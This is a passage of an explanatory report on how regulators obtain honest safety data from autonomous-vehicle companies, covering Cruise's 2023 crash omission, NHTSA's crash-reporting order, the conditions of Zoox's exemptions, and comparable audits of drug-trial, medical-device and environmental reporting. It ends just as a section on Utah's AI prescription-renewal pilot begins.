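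DMV also gets some information from people outside the companies. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must pass it to DMV within 72 hours. But after a traffic stop, the officer may leave the notice in the car, so DMV depends on the company to forward a record of its own violation.

A company that submits misleading data about its commercial service risks having its permit suspended. Under the new rules, DMV can also impose milder penalties, such as limiting a fleet's size or hours of operation. Previously, its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023. A milder penalty is easier to impose for a single misleading report, but DMV still needs a way to discover that the report is misleading.

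## Crash reports, the Cruise case and the Zoox exemption

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. The California DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. Cruise also left it out of the written reports it had to file with NHTSA under the federal crash-reporting order. That order applies to every company NHTSA names in it, but it requires much less than NHTSA later required from Zoox.

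### What the federal order requires

Before 2021, NHTSA learned about crashes of automated vehicles from journalists, the police or companies that chose to tell it, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required the manufacturers and operators on an attached list to report crashes. The agency has amended the order three times.

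The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash. Without those 30 seconds, a company would not have to report a crash like Pony.ai's, in which the system shut down 2.5 seconds before impact. A failed attempt to switch the automation on during that period also counts. The order also covers crashes in which the automated car touched nothing but allegedly caused another vehicle to hit something.

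A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Notice can come from its own cars, a news story or a lawsuit. For a fully automated car, the company has five days to report a crash if anyone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, if an airbag went off, or if a vehicle was towed away. It reports less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. It must also report crashes with less damage in some circumstances, for example if no other vehicle was involved. For driver-assistance systems, the company reports only the serious crashes, and a tow alone doesn't require a report.

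When Cruise had its crash, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and again within ten. NHTSA (2021) explained that it wanted the early report so it could follow up immediately, and the later one because companies needed time to gather details. Since June 2025, a single report within five days has replaced both. NHTSA may now hear of a death four days later, although a company that has had five days has less excuse for leaving out details.

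Until another change in 2025, companies filed a report every month even if they had no crashes. Now they file one only if they have something to report, so if a company sends nothing in March, NHTSA can't tell from its records whether the company had no crashes or failed to report one. A monthly statement of "no crashes" takes almost no effort to write, and a company that knowingly sends a false one is lying to the government.

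### What NHTSA publishes, and why it has no miles

NHTSA publishes the reports in spreadsheets that it updates monthly. Each entry lists the company, the vehicle model, the month, the type of road and what the car hit. NHTSA withholds the day and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. It refuses to treat most of the other information as confidential because the police usually release the same facts about ordinary crashes. Companies may ask it to keep a few fields confidential, including the narrative of what happened.

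The narrative can change how a crash looks. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Las Vegas in July 2026, with the street names blanked out. A table would list this as a Waymo crash that put two people in hospital. According to Waymo's narrative, its car was slowing for a stop sign when an SUV hit it from behind, struck a utility pole and rolled back into the Waymo car. Waymo wrote that account, but a reader can at least compare it with a police report.

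From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems, or about 80 a month. The order has produced results even without mileage data. By July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies about reported crashes had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

The order probably doesn't require companies to report mileage because NHTSA issued it to find safety defects, using its power to demand reports from anyone. One crash can reveal a defect however far the fleet has driven. Mileage is needed only to compare crash rates. The present order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA is drafting a permanent rule to replace it, which could require mileage.

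### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

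Cruise met officials from NHTSA, the DMV and the city the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, Cruise showed the DMV a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not say that the car had moved again. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in the meetings, but that a poor internet connection may have stopped officials from seeing all of it. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud because the staff had decided to rely on the video.

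Neither Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA nor its ten-day report mentioned the dragging, and a bad connection can't explain omissions from written reports.

The DMV learned from the other agency that the car had moved again, asked Cruise for the complete video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to test without drivers and to offer driverless service, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

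In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay fines of $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case on condition that Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance. In December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

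### What exposed the omission

The crash count could not have exposed the dragging, because Cruise had reported the crash and it appeared in NHTSA's data as one crash with a serious injury, whatever the car did afterwards. Mileage data wouldn't have helped either. The dragging came to light because more than one agency was asking questions, the agencies talked to each other, and a complete recording existed. If Cruise had briefed only the DMV, and the video had stopped at the first impact, the DMV might never have found out.

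The written reports mattered because they gave NHTSA and prosecutors a fixed version of Cruise's narrative to compare with the video, whereas people can disagree for months about what somebody showed or said in a meeting.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines, which came to about $2.1 million. General Motors was losing more than $2 billion a year on Cruise, so the fines equaled less than a day's losses. The $1.5 million that NHTSA collected is about 1% of the roughly $139 million maximum it can now impose for a related series of violations.

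But the DMV suspended the permits for the danger as well as the misrepresentation, so it isn't clear what Cruise would have gained by being candid. If managers believed that the DMV would suspend the permits anyway once it learned of the dragging, they had little to lose by keeping quiet. A regulator could change this by announcing in advance that a permit holder who reports a serious failure fully and promptly will face a shorter suspension than one who hides it.

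The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report, for at least two years, its fleet size, its mileage and whether its cars had drivers. The general order doesn't require any company to report this exposure data, but Cruise had to because of its violation.

### How Zoox came to need an exemption

Zoox at first insisted that its robotaxi needed no exemption and certified that the car met federal standards. In March 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how a car without a steering wheel could meet them. It inspected two of the cars and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report listing several apparent violations. Zoox maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but it applied for an exemption in June 2025.

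NHTSA could impose conditions quickly because it had just opened its programme for research and demonstration exemptions to vehicles built in the United States. Until that change in April 2025, the programme covered only imported vehicles. NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles under it from 2016 to 2025.

NHTSA (2025) attached 28 conditions to the permission it gave Zoox on 4 August 2025. Most of the useful evidence comes from the following reports:

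| Report | What Zoox had to tell NHTSA | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and injuries | Crashes, other contact that risked damage or injury, and any injury | One business day |
| Other incidents | Traffic citations, cars that staff had to recover from a traffic lane, stops of more than two minutes in a lane when the car needed outside help, and unexpected lane departures | Five business days |
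| Incidents abroad | Crashes and injuries involving a similar Zoox vehicle in another country | 72 hours |
| Monthly events | Unplanned disengagements, system failures, unplanned human inputs, attempts to reach a safe stop, lost connections of more than 15 seconds, and hard braking or acceleration | 15th of the next month |
| Mileage | Total miles for each vehicle | 15th of the next month |
| State and local reports | Copies of periodic safety reports to other authorities | Five business days after filing |

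The clause on incidents abroad stops Zoox from keeping failures off its record by testing risky software in another country first. NHTSA also required notice of any other situation in which a car endangered someone, so Zoox could not withhold a new kind of failure just because nobody had listed it.

### Fifty cars until the first data arrived

NHTSA limited Zoox to 50 cars on the road at once until it had submitted reports for a full month of operation, supplied some further measurements for August, and met with NHTSA and "reasonably" considered its feedback. This is staged expansion tied to the delivery of data.

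The legible part of the text sets no results that Zoox had to achieve. The cap would have been lifted whether Zoox reported three disengagements or thirty, unless NHTSA used its general power to change or suspend the permission. This gave Zoox less reason to hide a bad month. If NHTSA had promised to lift the cap only for a fleet with fewer than ten disengagements, reporting a tenth would have kept the cap in place.

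A month was also too short to show much about crashes. If 50 cars each drove 100 miles a day (an invented figure), they would cover 150,000 miles in 30 days. At the human rate of 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, they would average 0.6 crashes in that time, and more than half the time they would have none. Even a fleet that crashed three times as often as human drivers would have about a one in six chance of a month without any. The first month could therefore reveal frequent problems, such as cars that kept losing their connection, and show whether Zoox's reporting worked, but not whether the cars were safe enough for a larger fleet.

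### Gaps in the mileage and video clauses

Each month, Zoox had to report events only if they occurred during "interaction with the public", which includes all driving on public roads. But it had to report each car's total mileage, without separating miles on closed courses. Suppose a car has 20 events in 5,000 miles on public roads, a rate of 4 per thousand miles. If it also drives 5,000 miles on a private track, the reported figures give a rate of 2 per thousand. NHTSA could fix this by asking for public-road mileage separately.

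NHTSA restricted Zoox to named areas and to roads with low speed limits, such as 25 mph or less in San Francisco, so its miles were more alike than those of a company free to drive anywhere. The clause still didn't require Zoox to break down its mileage by road type, weather or software version. Zoox had to report the software version, location and weather for each event, but NHTSA could not calculate a separate rate for each version without knowing the miles driven on it.

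Zoox had to provide video of "the entire event" for crashes and injuries. That phrase is important after the Cruise case, but NHTSA didn't define when an event ends, so a company could argue that a crash ends when the car first stops. A regulator could rule this out by requiring footage until emergency workers have reached everyone involved, or until the car leaves the scene.

Zoox also had to keep video of every event in its monthly reports for at least four months and give it to NHTSA on request. If an event happened on 1 September, the report was due on 15 October and Zoox could delete the video on 1 January, which left NHTSA about 11 weeks to ask for it. The clause also covered only events listed in the report, which was a greater weakness. If an employee wrongly decided that a hard stop didn't count, Zoox didn't have to keep the recording that could reveal the mistake. Also requiring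 video from a random sample of ordinary driving would let NHTSA look for unlisted events.

Copies of state reports let NHTSA compare what Zoox told different authorities, which is roughly how Cruise's omission was discovered. But this clause covers only periodic reports. Cruise misled the DMV in a meeting, and Zoox would not have had to send NHTSA an account of a similar meeting. A regulator could close this gap by requiring copies of anything a permit holder gives another authority about a serious crash, including slides and video.

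NHTSA could also inspect the cars on request. Each year Zoox had to list every exempted vehicle and whether it was still on the road, and at the end it had to prove what had happened to each one. The agency therefore had a complete list, as the FAA does for experimental aircraft, and could tell if a vehicle was missing from the mileage reports.

### What NHTSA blacked out

The released letter omits both appendices, which list the vehicles and the exact routes. NHTSA also blacked out all of condition 8, some limits on remote driving, part of the description of how staff supervise the cars, the software version, and the name of the measurements that Zoox had to supply before expanding. The agency explains that Zoox had requested confidential treatment for this information.

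Some of this may be a real trade secret, but the published conditions are much less useful without the routes and measurements. Outsiders cannot tell whether Zoox drove on wide, quiet roads or through busy junctions, or whether the measurements used to approve a larger fleet had much to do with safety. If a company uses a measurement to justify a request for more freedom, the regulator should at least publish what is being measured, even if the values stay secret for a while.

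### The commercial exemption

Before Zoox, no company had received a federal exemption for commercial passenger service in cars without human controls. General Motors applied in 2018 and withdrew in 2020, then applied again in 2022 and withdrew in October 2024 (Shepardson, 2026). Zoox received its exemption on 30 July 2026. NHTSA (2026) made it effective from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allowed Zoox to build up to 2,500 cars in each of the two years. The terms continue to apply to each car for as long as it exists.

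Zoox's exemption contains a lasting condition that the company accept continued oversight. A separate "operational authorisation" sets out how Zoox may operate, and NHTSA can replace it when Zoox wants to expand or when a problem appears. NHTSA had rarely attached terms to commercial exemptions before, and when it did, it fixed them for the vehicle's lifetime. Fixed terms suited a car with an unusual headlamp, but a robotaxi's abilities can change with every software update.

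Under the first set of operating terms, as Baker Donelson describes them, Zoox must report disengagements, lane departures and moving violations monthly, and must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. It must also send video and police reports after incidents, and be able to stop every car if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. Carrier Management (2026) adds that all remote operators must work in the United States and that Zoox must publish maps of where its cars operate. The maps at least give outsiders some of the information NHTSA redacted in 2025.

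Updatable terms suit changing software better, but they can weaken a company's incentive to report candidly. Under the 2025 letter, Zoox knew what it had to deliver before it could put more than 50 cars on the road. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, now says the agency will adjust the terms according to how the cars behave, and much of what it knows about their behaviour comes from Zoox. If a bad month could delay entry to a new city, Zoox has a reason to classify doubtful events in its own favour. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing in advance which findings would lead it to refuse an expansion, and by treating incomplete reports more harshly than complete reports that show a bad month.

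The permitted fleet is also far larger than the actual one. Zoox had 105 cars when it recalled them all in July 2026. At 100 miles a day each, they would drive about 3.8 million miles a year. A fleet with the human crash rate would have about 16 police-reported crashes over that distance, which is enough to estimate Zoox's crash rate roughly. But that fleet would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of a death. At the same pace, 2,500 cars would drive about 91 million miles a year. They would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show a death rate no higher than the human one.

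### Are the monthly data public?

NHTSA will probably not publish the monthly reports. When it issues an operational authorisation, it places it in a public docket, an online file of documents. In its guidance on how it reviews applications, the agency also commits to publishing any decision to change or end an exemption, but it makes no similar commitment about monthly reports. On 1 August 2026, before any monthly report was due, the Zoox docket held documents including the petition's appendices, an owner's manual and guides for emergency workers.

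Outsiders can request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but Zoox can ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential. In the meantime, outsiders can read Zoox's recalls, its maps and the crash reports it files under the general order, but they still don't have the mileage.

This secrecy weakens another safeguard, the right of any interested person to petition NHTSA to change or end a commercial exemption. A local fire department could petition if robotaxis kept blocking its engines, but it would have to argue from the incidents it had seen, while Zoox and NHTSA would have the figures showing whether those incidents were typical.

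The process for granting the exemption was much more open. NHTSA had to publish Zoox's petition and invite comments before deciding (NHTSA, 2026). Congress required public scrutiny of Zoox's claim that the car would be safe, but the law does not seem to require similar scrutiny of how the car then performed.

### Why NHTSA still asks for disengagements

The California DMV stopped collecting disengagement reports in April 2026, largely because drivers often took over as a precaution, which inflated the count. This is much less of a problem for a Zoox car, which has no steering wheel for anyone inside to grab.

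NHTSA's 2025 definition also left less to the company's judgement. A disengagement counted if the automation switched off "for any reason" at a time or place that Zoox had not planned before the trip, so Zoox didn't have to decide whether safety had required it. NHTSA asked for a description of each event and could ask for the video, so it could tell harmless resets from dangerous failures. The agency was also studying one company rather than publishing a ranking of many.

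In a car without a driver, advice from a remote assistant often replaces a takeover, so NHTSA may learn more from the number of unplanned human inputs than from the number of disengagements. The inputs include times when an assistant only confirmed what the car proposed to do. California, by contrast, does not count an immobilisation when a stuck car drives off after remote advice.

Zoox could lower this count without improving its cars. It could arrange in advance for an assistant to help at a difficult junction, so that the help was no longer "unplanned". It could also program its cars to ask for help less often, which might make them more dangerous. The other measures offer some protection against this, because it is harder to improve several figures at once without improving the car. A car that should have asked for help may instead brake hard, cross a lane line or sit in traffic for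 more than two minutes, and Zoox had to report all of those.

NHTSA also covered hard braking more fully than California does. It asked for every case above 0.5 g, or about 4.9 metres per second squared, on any road. California uses almost the same threshold but only where the speed limit is at least 35 mph, so its measure would have missed all the hard braking on the San Francisco streets where Zoox could operate in 2025.

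### From one company's reports to a national standard

NHTSA began work in March 2026 on the first federal performance standards for automated driving, and Morrison expects to have them by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The Zoox exemption ends six months earlier. NHTSA is also paying for a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for the standards, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

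By law, a federal vehicle standard must be practicable and objective, and a manufacturer must be able to test whether its car complies. A limit on disengagements would be a poor standard because a company could meet it by driving on easy roads. The monthly reports are more useful for deciding what to test. If many events involve cars that misjudge a right turn, NHTSA can design a right-turn test that measures how far a car strays from its lane.

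Zoox's data alone isn't enough to decide where to set the pass mark. Its cars have their own sensors and software and have operated mainly in a few areas, so a test based on their failures might miss problems that occur in a Waymo or a Tesla. NHTSA would need similar reports from other companies, which it could request under the general order or through the consortium.

The rulemaking may eventually make some of the data public. American courts have generally required agencies to disclose the main technical data behind a proposed rule so that people can comment on them. NHTSA could meet this requirement with summaries, but it would struggle to base a standard on Zoox's monthly reports without revealing anything about them.

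### What has come out so far

The most informative public findings come from recalls. On 26 August 2025, three weeks after NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption, a Zoox car made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its field data until early December and found 62 unnecessary lane crossings, which it reported in its recall. During the search, NHTSA and Zoox discussed the frequency and cause of the crossings. A reporting condition should encourage this kind of investigation, in which one incident leads the company to look for others. But Zoox had reason to search even without the exemption, because manufacturers must recall cars with safety defects.

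On 20 June 2026 a Zoox car apparently drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). Zoox recalled its whole fleet because the cars might not detect heavy smoke. In its 2025 letter, NHTSA had banned Zoox from operating in heavy smoke, with an exception for sudden hazards, but a car cannot comply with the ban if it doesn't detect the smoke. A regulator that limits the conditions in which a system may operate therefore needs evidence that the system, or someone watching it, can detect when those conditions no longer hold.

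NHTSA granted the commercial exemption only weeks after this recall. Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) reports that Zoox announced paid rides in Las Vegas would start in the second week of August. Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) reports that the company extended service to the city's airport in September. Zoox still needed state permits before it could charge for rides in California.

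Tesla has tried self-certification, which Zoox gave up. It certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs itself instead of asking for an exemption, and NHTSA is investigating (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). If NHTSA accepts the certification, Tesla will have cars without steering wheels on the road and no exemption that requires it to report their mileage.

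## Audits that compare reports with an independent record

The California DMV could establish what Cruise had left out because the robotaxi had filmed the whole crash. More often, the company that writes a report also holds the only data behind it, so nobody else can tell what is missing. Researchers have measured selective reporting in a few fields where a second record exists, mainly drug trials, medical devices and pollution.

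### Antidepressant trials in journals and in FDA's files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. It has had much more freedom over what it publishes in medical journals. The FDA releases its reviews of the drugs it approves, so outsiders can compare them with the journal articles.

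In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared published articles with FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and the researchers looked for a published article on each trial.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published, in line with FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
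|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. FDA judged that only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) had succeeded. The average effect of the drugs was 32% larger in the journals than in FDA's data, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

A failed trial can look like a success if the article emphasises the wrong result. Before a trial starts, researchers choose a primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the drug worked, but they usually record other outcomes too. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one will is about 40%, and the article can present that one first. FDA reviewers judge the trial by its primary outcome, so the change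 in emphasis doesn't mislead them.

Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable results or journals had rejected them. A regulator would need to know which, because a reporting condition binds the company, not the journal.

The problem extends beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives examples from 40 medical conditions, although a collection of examples can't show how common the bias is.

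FDA's public files also have gaps. They omit trials that a company ran after approval. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers asked FDA for its trial data on six antidepressants. The material FDA sent did not include the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo. The researchers found data for four of the nine on a manufacturer's website.

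### Did registration help?

To register a clinical trial, a researcher enters its primary outcome and expected completion date in a public database before anyone knows the result. Readers can later check whether the trial was published and whether the article emphasises the registered outcome. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to post the results of many trials as well.

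In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials accurately. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were reported accurately, two were reported in a way that conflicted with FDA's verdict, and six went unpublished. The share of negative trials reported accurately was therefore 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs by the update's count. The gap between the journals' and FDA's estimates of the drugs' effect had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations.

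The update also lists each trial's registration number. All 22 trials with a number were published, while six of the eight without one were not. This suggests that registration may make a trial harder to leave unpublished. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so decisions about one product could explain most of the pattern. Journals that required registration may also have refused unregistered trials. The newer trials were also typically three times as large as the older ones, which probably made them harder to ignore.

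Registration did not guarantee honest articles either, because both of the trials whose articles conflicted with FDA's verdict had registration numbers.

### Missing results on the public registry

The main American registry is a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors of trials covered by the 2007 law must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of the primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The law covers many trials of drugs and devices but not the earliest stage of testing. The site held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, and the law did not cover most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

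Anyone can audit the registry, because it shows when a trial ended and whether it has results. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials by name and calculates the fines the US government could have imposed.

FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely covered and past their deadline. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that FDA did not disclose the period it examined or the split between drugs and devices. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) looked at 6,763 studies linked to drugs that FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. Sponsors took more than a year on average to post results, though some delays may have been lawful because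 the rules allow exceptions.

FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Two lawyers, Wicks and Clissold (2026), say in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that in their experience results usually go unreported because of missed deadlines, staff turnover or sponsors that no longer exist. The registry shows that a result is missing but not what it was, so a researcher would need FDA's own files on those trials to check these explanations.

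A sponsor can also keep a trial from appearing overdue. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites work by Jones and colleagues showing that researchers had left some completed trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. A fixed calendar deadline, like the one for Zoox's monthly reports, doesn't have this weakness.

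FDA has rarely used its powers. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The next step would be a "pre-notice", which gives the recipient 30 days before FDA looks at the trial again. A formal notice of noncompliance would come after that. Wicks and Clissold count 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. At about 18 pre-notices a year, FDA would need some 170 years to send one for each of the 3,000 trials.

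The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, gives the maximum fine as $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year's delay. A campaign group petitioned FDA to impose such fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion. It has continued to send letters, and Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*, reports that Duchesnay and Addex received noncompliance letters in October.

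Sponsors seem to do better when FDA asks for a particular study as part of an approval. In July 2026, RAPS described research on drugs that FDA approved with required or promised further studies. The makers completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and published the vast majority of the results. Completing and publishing a study is an easier standard than posting results on the registry within a year, so the comparison is only suggestive.

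### Device reports that only FDA could read

For about 20 years, the FDA exempted some medical device makers from reporting certain injuries and malfunctions in its public database, MAUDE, if they sent the agency nonpublic summaries instead.

KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* traces the alternative summary reporting programme to a surge in reports from device companies. After scandals over under-reporting, the companies faced criminal penalties and began sending thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, which about 15 FDA staff had to review. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, proposed that companies regularly send a spreadsheet of well-known problems, so that reviewers could quickly spot new problems or sudden increases. FDA published the list of exempted devices at first but later stopped.

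The exemption made some devices look far safer than they were. Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails. In 2016 the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while FDA received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the exemption. Surgeons who relied on MAUDE therefore saw fewer than 1% of the reports. After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

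The exemption also distorted trends in the public data. Medtronic reported about 1,000 injuries and malfunctions involving its surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it lost the exemption. Someone who saw only those figures might have concluded that the staples had suddenly become dangerous.

Journalists exposed the programme in 2019. They had searched public records for mentions of exemptions, filed freedom of information requests and questioned the FDA for months before it confirmed the programme's existence. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told them he had never heard of the programme. KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA* reported that the commissioner at the time, Scott Gottlieb, had no immediate plans to release the data.

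That June, Shuren announced in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that FDA had ended the programme, revoked the last 13 of its 108 exemptions and published the data. MedTech Dive puts the total at more than six million reports, while KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* gives 5.7 million because its reporters counted each report number only once.

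Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million of these and dental implants for 2.1 million. Millions of people use such devices, so the totals don't show that the devices are unusually dangerous. The data also included 176 deaths, although companies were not supposed to report deaths this way, except for some linked to older heart valves. Fifty-nine of the deaths did not qualify for that exception, and the journalists found corrections for only eight. The FDA said it normally contacted the manufacturer about such errors.

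Soon after the first article, FDA began a review of stapler safety, and it later moved staplers into a category with stricter oversight. The agency had been receiving the hidden reports since about 2001, so publicity apparently prompted action that the reports alone had not.

Manufacturers can still summarise malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, for more than 5,600 types of device. The summaries now go into MAUDE, where one entry may represent 156 events, so counting entries gives the wrong total. FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* describes a partial remedy, a separate field for the number of events. MAUDE still doesn't record how many procedures doctors perform with each device, as *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* notes, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

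### What polluters chose to confess

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its audit policy in 1995 to encourage companies to look for their own violations. Its fines recover what a company saved by breaking the rule and add a punitive amount. The EPA waives the punitive amount if the company finds the violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm.

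*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations self-disclosed in 137 cases under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with more than 20,000 that EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but only 17% of the others. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for a self-disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in EPA's administrative cases and $527,236 in court cases.

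The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. In 511 of those violations, it had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

The structure of the discount may explain why companies confessed to such minor violations. Let *F* be the whole fine, *x* the punitive share and *p* the chance that EPA will find the violation by itself. A company that reports pays *F*(1 − *x*), and one that stays silent expects to pay *pF*. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

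*x > 1 − p*

The punitive part was 98% of GTE's fine, so it gained by reporting if it thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. Now suppose a factory faces a fine of $1 million, half of it to recover what it saved by not installing a filter. Reporting is cheaper for the factory only if its chance of being caught is above 50%. (The factory is invented.)

Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation against others. Missing paperwork may be easier to find than a leak, and a company that admits to a leak may face private lawsuits. Some companies may also have confessed to small violations to distract EPA from large ones. The policy excluded serious harm, which explains part of the difference. The study therefore shows that EPA learned mostly about minor violations, but it does not show that companies had found serious ones and hidden them.

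*Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies whose violations EPA had discovered. Here too, companies were more likely to use the policy for violations of reporting requirements than for more serious emissions or permit violations.

But disclosing a minor violation can still be a sign of a well-run company. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less. In a working paper from the same project, both effects appeared only at facilities that already had clean records. A regulator that rewards every disclosure with fewer inspections would therefore be making a mistake, and would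 lose the independent record it needs to check later reports.

### Registration, complete files and penalties

Registration commits sponsors before they know whether the result will be embarrassing. It is inexpensive, and outsiders can use it without the regulator's help, but it shows only that something is missing or has changed.

A complete file also shows what the missing results were. Companies give FDA their failed antidepressant trials because they can't get approval without submitting all their trials, which is a stronger incentive than a fine FDA hardly ever imposes. A file that only the regulator can read has limited use. FDA had thousands of stapler reports, but surgeons could not use them to choose a safer instrument.

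Penalties matter most for sponsors that wouldn't report results just because of registration or habit. Suppose a company would gain $100,000 by withholding a trial's results for a year. A fine of $5.5 million would deter it if it saw more than about a 2% chance of having to pay. But there were only eight formal notices in about five years, so the company could reasonably assume the chance was much lower. Still, about 70% of the trials in FDA's analysis had results, so most sponsors comply even without a serious threat of fines. For the rest, a regulator could use an automatic penalty, such as a permission that lapses when a report is overdue.

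### Harm that neither record contains

Two records can agree and both be incomplete. If the doctors running a trial never ask about a side effect, it will be missing from both the journal article and FDA's file. Turner and colleagues compared only how well the drugs worked, so they did not measure selective reporting of harm, even where doctors had recorded the harm. Similarly, if a stapler jams and the surgeon fixes it without telling anyone, the event reaches neither of FDA's databases. Kwazneski's survey helped because he asked the users directly.

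Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events are missing from both records. Suppose a company logs 60 faults, a separate survey of users finds 40, and 30 faults are on both lists. The company logged 30 of the 40 faults in the survey, or 75%. If it logged the same share of all faults, there were about 80 in total. The two lists contain 70 different faults, so about ten are missing from both.

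This works only if the faults that users notice are no easier for the company to detect than the faults users miss. In practice, obvious faults tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any kind of harm that neither the company nor its users can recognise.

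## Supervised pilots of AI under waived rules

In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic, a health technology company, start renewing prescriptions with AI. The pilot's main safety test was whether physicians reviewing the same cases agreed with the AI. In the first five months, they agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, so they were a much less independent check than FDA's files were on the antidepressant trials.

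### What Utah waived

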